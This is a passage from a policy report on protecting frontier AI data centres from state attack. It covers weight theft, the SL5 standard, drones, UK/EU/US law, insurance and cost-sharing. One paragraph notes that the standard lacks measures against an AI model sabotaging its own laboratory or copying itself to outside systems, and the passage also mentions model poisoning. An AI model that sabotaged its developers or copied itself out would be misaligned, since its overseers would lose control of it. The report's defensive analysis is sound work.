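or about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabit a second, the same copy would take 16 million seconds, about 185 days. The figures are invented, and a patient state might accept such a wait, but it would have to stay hidden for the whole time and leave little room on the link for anyone else.

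The same limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites. In ordinary distributed training, the sites repeatedly send each other an update for every weight. A full update is therefore about as large as the model, and in the example it would also take 185 days to send. Even compressed a thousandfold, it would take more than four hours, and training can involve many thousands of updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but they call the idea speculative.

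Training inside a single facility avoids this problem. Researchers there would still have to wait for testing and approval before running a new program on the protected model. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and new outside data would stay in a separate area until software and a person had checked it. A company racing a competitor would notice these delays, which may be why the standard aims to keep SL5 available instead of asking laboratories to adopt it now.

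A company that keeps each enclave in one building could still survive the loss of one if it had already carried a copy of its weights to another on an encrypted drive. Availability is among the standard's aims, but the main controls in its overview are designed to keep out people, signals and malicious code, and none of them would stop a drone.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The draft has no measures specifically against an AI model that tries to sabotage its own laboratory or copy itself to outside systems, although defences against human insiders would help. It requires companies to screen outside data for poisoning, but says the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

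Today's AI chips also fall short of the standard, which calls for processors that keep a model secret even when an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on that computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A laboratory has to persuade a chipmaker to change the design years in advance, because spending more on its own security staff can't fix the problem.

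Staff vetting is the clearest example of a security measure that a firm may be unable to manage without a state's help. The standard sorts employees into five levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each step. It describes this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government security clearance. A company can interview a candidate's former colleagues, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to learn whether the candidate has met a foreign officer. The standard suggests closing this gap through classified contracts, intelligence sharing or new legal powers, and leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough.

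These controls would do little for a model that a company sells to the public. An isolated network can't answer customers' requests over the internet, so the model has to run elsewhere, where distillers can query it and more people and machines come near its weights. SL5 could protect a laboratory's most advanced unreleased model while an older one on sale remained exposed.

### The case for doubting the assessments

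Many assessments infer what a state intends from what it could do, which is one reason to doubt them. Russian recruits can burn a substation, and Chinese hackers can stay inside a utility for months, but neither fact shows that Russia or China has decided to attack AI. Banerjee and Aarne partly accept this point for their own subject, since they don't expect states to spend much on degrading AI models yet.

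Another reason is that companies can profit from alarm. *AI Security Priorities* is unusually frank about this. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI companies. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop, and the red-teaming specifications, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, could expand the market for its services. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, asked independent reviewers to look specifically for this kind of bias. That is a real safeguard, though reviewers can more easily judge a finished method than notice questions nobody thought to ask.

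The assessments are also less independent of one another than they look. *AI Security Priorities* has 12 authors, three of whom appear in the acknowledgements of the SL5 standard. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people have the right expertise, but when two documents agree, both may reflect the judgement of the same few people.

Researchers also tend to think their own subject is neglected. Banerjee and Aarne, who study tampering with models, consider availability well addressed because outages cost companies money. The American Security Project, which studies outages, wants $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030. The permanent loss of customers' data in Bahrain suggests that this financial incentive had not led companies to prepare for a war, so the American Security Project has the better evidence on this point.

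None of this makes the warnings false, and some have strong cases behind them.

| Claim | Best public case | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| States will attack data centres | Strikes by Iran, Russia and Ukraine in 2026 | Whether a state would do so in peacetime |
| States hide in utilities that data centres need | Volt Typhoon at Littleton | Whether any intruder was interested in AI |
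| Chinese companies copy served models | Campaigns described by Anthropic and three US agencies | Whether the state directed them |
| State hackers can reach AI companies through shared software | The axios attack, which reached OpenAI | Whether they meant to |
| States steal model weights | None confirmed up to December 2025 | Everything |
| States poison commercial models | None, only an individual researcher's reported work on DeepSeek's R1 | Everything |
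| States secretly sabotage AI data centres | None confirmed, only Gladstone AI's unnamed failed attack | Who was responsible |

The usual reply to sceptics is that covert operations leave few public traces. How much this helps depends on the type of attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and that such a theft would have a 20% chance of becoming public. After hearing of no theft, the chance that one has happened is

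0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%,

so the silence has barely changed anything. If the question is whether a state has burned down a large data centre in peacetime, which would have perhaps a 95% chance of becoming public, the same silence reduces 50% to about 5%.

The reply therefore works well for theft and poisoning but badly for arson. Even for theft, it only explains why the sceptics' evidence is weak. The lack of reported thefts still makes it slightly less likely that one has happened, and can never make it more likely, so anyone who believes that a theft has probably happened needs another reason. The value of the weights and the poor security at many laboratories are reasons to expect attempts, but weaker reasons to think that one has already succeeded.

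Better reporting would make the argument easier to settle. If a law or a trusted confidential channel raised the chance of a theft being reported from 20% to 80%, a period with no reports would lower a 50% estimate that a theft had occurred to about 17%. Companies would have some reason to welcome this, because a clean record would be stronger evidence that nothing had been stolen, but they would also have to report thefts that they can now keep secret.

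## Who must defend what: firms and states in Britain, the EU, the United States and the Gulf

Britain, the EU and the United States leave most of the work of protecting a data centre to the companies that own and use it, but differ in how much of that work the law requires. A company can lock its doors and update its software, but it generally may not shoot down a drone and can't punish a foreign government. Several important tasks are assigned to neither companies nor governments.

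| Task | Who has the duty | Who has the legal power | Who has the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the site | The operator, by law in the EU and soon in Britain | The operator inside the fence, police outside it | The operator against intruders, armed forces against missiles |
| Secure networks | Each firm for its own | Each firm | Large cloud firms, but few small utilities |
| Vet staff | The employer, though often not by law | The employer for ordinary checks, the state for secret files | Mostly the state |
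| Share intelligence | Firms must report some incidents | Both | States have secret intelligence, firms have logs |
| Stop drones | The state, but not for any particular site | Armed forces, some police and agencies | Mostly armed forces |
| Attribute attacks | Nobody | Anyone can accuse, only states can prosecute | Firms and states together |
| Retaliate | Nobody | States | States |
| Pay for loss | Depends on contracts and insurance policies | Courts settle disputes, governments can choose to help | Insurers up to a limit, then governments |

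### Guarding buildings and networks

Britain made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Operators gained priority help from the security agencies and a team of officials to watch for threats, but no new duties. The UK government acknowledges that data centres still face no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to fill that gap. The House of Lords amended it in autumn 2026 and MPs have since debated it again, but at the end of November the government still only planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Under the bill, data centres would become an essential service, like energy, water and health, and the communications regulator Ofcom would supervise them, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. Operators would have to manage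 physical as well as cyber risks, report serious incidents within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and warn customers likely to be affected.

The Bill covers sites with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. At 100 kilowatts a rack, ten racks of AI training hardware would reach the lower threshold and 100 the higher one, so almost any site big enough to train a leading model would be covered. In August Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to let Ofcom include a data centre of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

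Even after the Bill passes, the rules for data centres, the reporting deadlines and the government's new power to give firms orders in a national security emergency will need further regulations to take effect, most of them after a consultation. Microsoft has asked for a change to the definition, because a cloud company that owns its data centres could face two sets of duties for the same operations.

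The EU already has binding rules. Its 2022 NIS2 directive requires data-centre and cloud providers to protect their systems and the physical surroundings of those systems. Detailed rules from the European Commission cover perimeters, power supplies and entry controls, and require providers to report compromised physical access to a data centre even if the intruder takes nothing.

EU member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. The Netherlands finished on 15 August 2026, 22 months late, according to The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). The Dutch law applies to an estimated 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies.

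A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience directive, deals with physical threats such as sabotage. It requires companies that a government has identified as critical to assess these threats and harden their premises, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from those duties because NIS2 already covers it. Governments must still identify critical data centres and support them, and may impose stricter national rules. An electricity company and the data centre next door can therefore own identical transformers but have to protect them under different laws.

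Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A laboratory that rents all its computing can't physically secure the buildings itself, so it has to meet the duty by choosing its suppliers carefully and writing security into their contracts.

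The United States has no comparable federal rule for commercial AI data centres. A 2024 presidential memorandum divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. Data centres are not a separate sector, so their operators answer to different agencies depending on whom they serve. The American Security Project wants Congress to make AI data centres the 17th sector, with minimum standards for physical and cyber security. Commercial cloud sites that host federal systems must already meet the government's FedRAMP requirements, which include physical security.

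Elsewhere, the owners decide what security to require. Bloomberg Government found in April 2026 that the largest technology companies mostly set their own security requirements, and that the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new ones. Companies that share a building also share responsibility for what goes wrong, so each may assume that another is watching the cooling controls.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A good auditor might notice that a data centre is badly protected. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and those three commitments do not oblige the government to protect data centres.

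### Checking staff

The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires American data centres to run background checks on the people they hire, though a contract, a state law or sector rules may. This matters because North Korean workers have taken remote jobs under false names, and because the American electricity industry gave insiders the highest score of any threat to the grid in its January 2026 risk assessment.

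In the EU, the Critical Entities Resilience directive lets critical companies ask the authorities to check people in sensitive jobs, including their criminal records. Article 8 excludes data centres from this provision too. The NIS2 rules still require operators to verify the background of staff where the job calls for it, but an operator with only those rules to use must rely on references and whatever records the employee can supply.

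*AI Security Priorities* recommends a vetting system adapted to people with access to sensitive AI, as part of closer cooperation between governments and laboratories. This could give employers the intelligence checks that the SL5 standard can't provide. But a false suspicion in a secret file could end an engineer's career without the engineer learning why, so the system would need an appeals process.

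### Warnings and reports

Britain's Bill and NIS2 set out when companies must report, but no general rule obliges an intelligence agency to tell a company what it knows. The agency may have a good reason to stay silent, since a warning can reveal how it learned of the plot.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre for sharing information about AI security, AI-ISAC. In April 2026 data-centre companies were still using IT-ISAC, an older body for the whole IT industry. Its director told Bloomberg Government that these companies were in regular contact with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia, but that CISA had been largely silent since a partial government shutdown began. The shutdown had also stopped CISA's work on how a data-centre failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare.

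American companies also need legal protection to share what they find. A 2015 law shielded them from liability for passing technical signs of an attack to the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026. Company lawyers will be slow to approve a permanent arrangement for sharing data if the protection can lapse each autumn.

### What the laboratories promise

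Anthropic has been the most explicit about what its security does not cover. Its ASL-3 standard, adopted in May 2025 for its more capable models, excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. It set research goals for better security but did not promise to stop the most capable states.

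The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. At SL4, Google would aim to withstand some state attacks, but not one that a state made a top priority. The framework presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because strong security at one laboratory achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another.

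The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities and lists suitable controls, but it does not guarantee that they would stop a state. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which all three companies signed, signatories must name the attackers they are defending against, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. A developer should therefore list state hackers if it expects them, but it makes that judgement itself.

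All these promises are mainly about keeping weights from thieves, not about keeping a site running.

### Stopping drones

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards concern keeping people out of the building. An operator can add radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect a drone, but aviation law usually forbids jamming it or shooting it down without official permission. In Britain, using a jammer is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. In the United States, destroying a drone is a federal crime because the law treats drones as aircraft. Congress has made exceptions for a few federal departments and, since December 2025, for trained state and local police, but not for private security guards.

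These bans are reasonable because a jammer can disrupt phones and aircraft navigation as well as the drone, and a guard who fires at a hobbyist's camera drone may hit someone's house. Jamming would also not always work, because some newer drones send no radio signals.

Police with the power to stop a drone can rarely reach the site in time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in 108 seconds. If a sensor detects it at that distance and a guard takes 30 seconds to decide it is a threat, the police have 78 seconds to arrive and stop it. Their power is therefore of little use unless officers are already there with the right equipment. Governments could post trained police at the largest sites and charge the owners. This would cause fewer accidents than giving every security guard a jammer.

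The Gulf states' armed forces and their American allies are responsible for air defence in the region. The UAE operates American-made Patriot and THAAD batteries, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. THAAD is designed to intercept ballistic missiles, so it cannot stop a cheap drone flying low over the water.

Even a strong defence can't guarantee the safety of one building. If defenders stop 95% of drones and an attacker sends 20 at the same data centre, the chance that at least one gets through is

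1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Commanders also have to divide their interceptors among airports, refineries, desalination plants and military bases. A cloud company can ask for protection, but it has no say in which sites are defended first. It does choose where to build, and Martin thinks the recent attacks will make new Gulf projects harder to justify, while countries as large as the United States and China have more room to build far from a likely war.

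American companies in the Gulf cannot count on Washington to defend their sites either. The American Security Project says no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI infrastructure abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts it. A 2023 agreement commits the United States and Bahrain only to consult each other on a response when Bahrain faces outside aggression, and Amazon is not a party to it. If sites linked to American companies keep coming under attack, Gulf governments may prefer Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Chinese companies' servers would also need protection from stray drones.

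### Attribution and retaliation

A company can publish an accusation, as Anthropic did over distillation, and often has the best evidence. But the logs from one intrusion may be spread among the landlord's cooling controls, the cloud provider's servers and the laboratory's accounts. A&O Shearman's *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks* advises operators to collect logs in one place beforehand, because they are hard to gather from many separate machines during an attack.

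Police and intelligence agencies can get evidence that companies can't, such as a suspect's phone or an intercepted call. But a government doesn't have to publish its conclusion, and may withhold it to protect a source or avoid a quarrel before a summit. The victim may then never learn who attacked it, even though its own government knows.

Companies may not retaliate by breaking into an attacker's computers, which would normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States or the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. It could also harm an innocent owner whose router the attackers had hijacked. Companies can close accounts, withdraw services or sue. Governments can impose sanctions, expel diplomats, mount cyber operations or use force, but they have no obligation to do so for a particular company.

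A US law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to report by December 2026 on how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. Commercial sites that run military workloads could benefit, but a data centre that only trains a chatbot probably would not.

### Insurance and the question of who did it

Ordinary property insurance commonly excludes war damage, so a company with buildings in a war zone usually needs separate cover. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. These policies must also set out how the insurer and customer will decide whether a state was responsible. The exclusion would probably apply to an attack that blacked out a country, but might not apply to one that stopped a single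 data centre.

The best-known insurance dispute began with NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017 and cost the American drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck, ruling that the exclusion covered military action, not a cyberattack on a company far from any battlefield. Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

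That ruling helps companies with similar wording, but insurers have since written narrower policies. A drone strike also looks much more like military action than a computer virus does. If a state denies the strike, the insurer usually has to prove that the exclusion applies, and the company may wait years for its money.

If a government blames a foreign state for an attack, its own companies could therefore lose their insurance cover. The accusation may help to deter further attacks, but a company that has already been attacked has a reason to hope that officials keep quiet. A&O Shearman advises operators to check their cover for such gaps in advance.

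### A fire at a leased site

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory rents AI processors from a cloud firm with a data centre in an EU country at peace. The cloud firm leases the building from a landlord, and a utility's substation stands just outside the fence. At three in the morning, a small drone drops burning material on the landlord's transformers, and the fire spreads to the substation. A guard sees the drone on a screen for 100 seconds and calls the police, who arrive 12 minutes later.

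The landlord must report the fire under NIS2, with a first warning within 24 hours. The cloud firm must report separately if its service fails badly enough. The utility must also report under the Critical Entities Resilience directive if the government has listed it as critical. The laboratory will have to show the Commission that it took adequate care of physical infrastructure it neither owned nor guarded, although none of the four had a legal way to stop the drone.

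A&O Shearman argues that a landlord can't use a lease to shift power and cooling risks to its tenants. The lease can still settle which party stops paying the other. Suppose new transformers take four months to arrive, with the following losses (all figures are invented).

| Firm | Main losses | Total | Insurance, if no exclusion applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Repairs and lost rent | €50 million | €50 million |
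| Cloud firm | Lost sales, less the rent it saves | €80 million | €40 million |
| Laboratory | Dearer computing elsewhere and a late product | €100 million | None |
| Utility | Repairs | €10 million | None |
| All four | | €240 million | €90 million |

Even with no dispute, insurance covers only three-eighths of the loss. The laboratory is worst off, because its contract lets it stop paying for computing it can't use but doesn't compensate it for the delay.

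The investigation then finds drone parts that match two earlier attacks, and officials privately put the chance that a foreign state ordered this one at 70%. The state denies it. A civil court normally asks whether something is more likely than not, so on this evidence the insurers could show that a state was responsible. If their exclusions cover state sabotage in peacetime, they keep the €90 million. The government wants to be 90% sure before it imposes sanctions, so it does nothing. At any confidence between 50% and 90%, the four firms would get neither their insurance money nor a response from their government.

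In Britain, once the new rules start, the landlord would report to Ofcom and the government could order it to take precautions against an imminent second attack. In the United States, the landlord might have to tell only its customers and investors. The insurance dispute would be much the same in all three places.

### Who should pay

The case for making companies pay is that they choose where to build, how many spares to keep and whether to run a second site, and they earn the profits. If taxpayers covered the losses, a company would have less reason to avoid a dangerous location. Grant Geyer of Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, argues in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* that boards should decide which services must keep running and should rehearse the loss of an entire cloud region. Similarly, under Britain's Bill, regulators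 would recover the full costs of supervision from the companies they oversee.

A company acting alone may still buy too little protection. Suppose that in the example, spare transformers and fireproof screens would cost €1.2 million a year. They would cut the total loss from an attack from €240 million to €40 million, and the landlord's share from €50 million to €10 million. With a 1% chance of attack each year, the expected saving is €2 million a year across the four firms but only €400,000 for the landlord. The landlord therefore won't buy the equipment alone, and good insurance would give it even less reason to.

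The cloud firm and the laboratory would gain enough to cover the difference through a slightly higher rent, so that doesn't by itself justify public money. Public money makes more sense when much of the harm would fall on people outside these contracts, such as patients at a hospital whose records are in the same building. *AI Security Priorities* favours public funding for security that no company could justify commercially. A government could limit a subsidy to the part of the cost that the companies' own savings don't cover.

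Companies cannot provide some defences, even by acting together. If an air-defence battery cost €50 million a year, it would never be worthwhile for a site with an expected loss of €2.4 million a year, but it might be worthwhile for a government that could also use it to protect a port, an airport and a city. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from "a bomb being dropped by an F-16".

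Companies need states to defend them against bombs and to retaliate against other states, but they can also use this as an excuse for neglecting their own security. Foreign states may have been behind the intrusion at Littleton and the altered axios package that reached OpenAI, but a firewall update would have prevented the first and pinning the package version would have prevented the second.

State help also tends to bring state control. Britain said on 3 December 2026 that it would ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. Data centres are designated as critical national infrastructure, which at first brought them only help but could soon bar them from paying to recover their data. The ban might protect the industry as a whole, because criminals would expect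 less money, but it might also leave an individual company unable to recover from an attack.

The British Bill's powers over AI companies are disputed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that a clause tabled in October would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the Bill's AI clause as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent, and complains that it is too weak because companies would still not have to report near misses. The government also rejected the most direct form of control, a "kill switch" proposed by Lord Clement-Jones that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Even without the kill switch, a law about protecting infrastructure now includes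 powers over AI companies' conduct.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for dividing security work between firms and states. In Britain, armed officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary guard civil nuclear sites, largely at the operators' expense. American operators hire their own guards, and the regulator defines how strong an attacking force those guards must be able to repel. But under a federal rule from 1967, operators need not design a plant to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The federal government took on that danger when it licensed private companies to build reactors.

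Responsibility for defending data centres would be better divided by the strength of an attack than by who ordered it. Under the 1967 rule, responsibility can depend on whether the attacker is a foreign enemy, which nobody may know during a deniable attack. A regulator could instead require operators to withstand a few intruders with petrol, a stolen password or the loss of one substation, whoever is behind them. The state would be responsible for stopping missiles and large drones. Public insurance could pay for damage from those weapons without waiting for attribution, and charge higher premiums in dangerous places.
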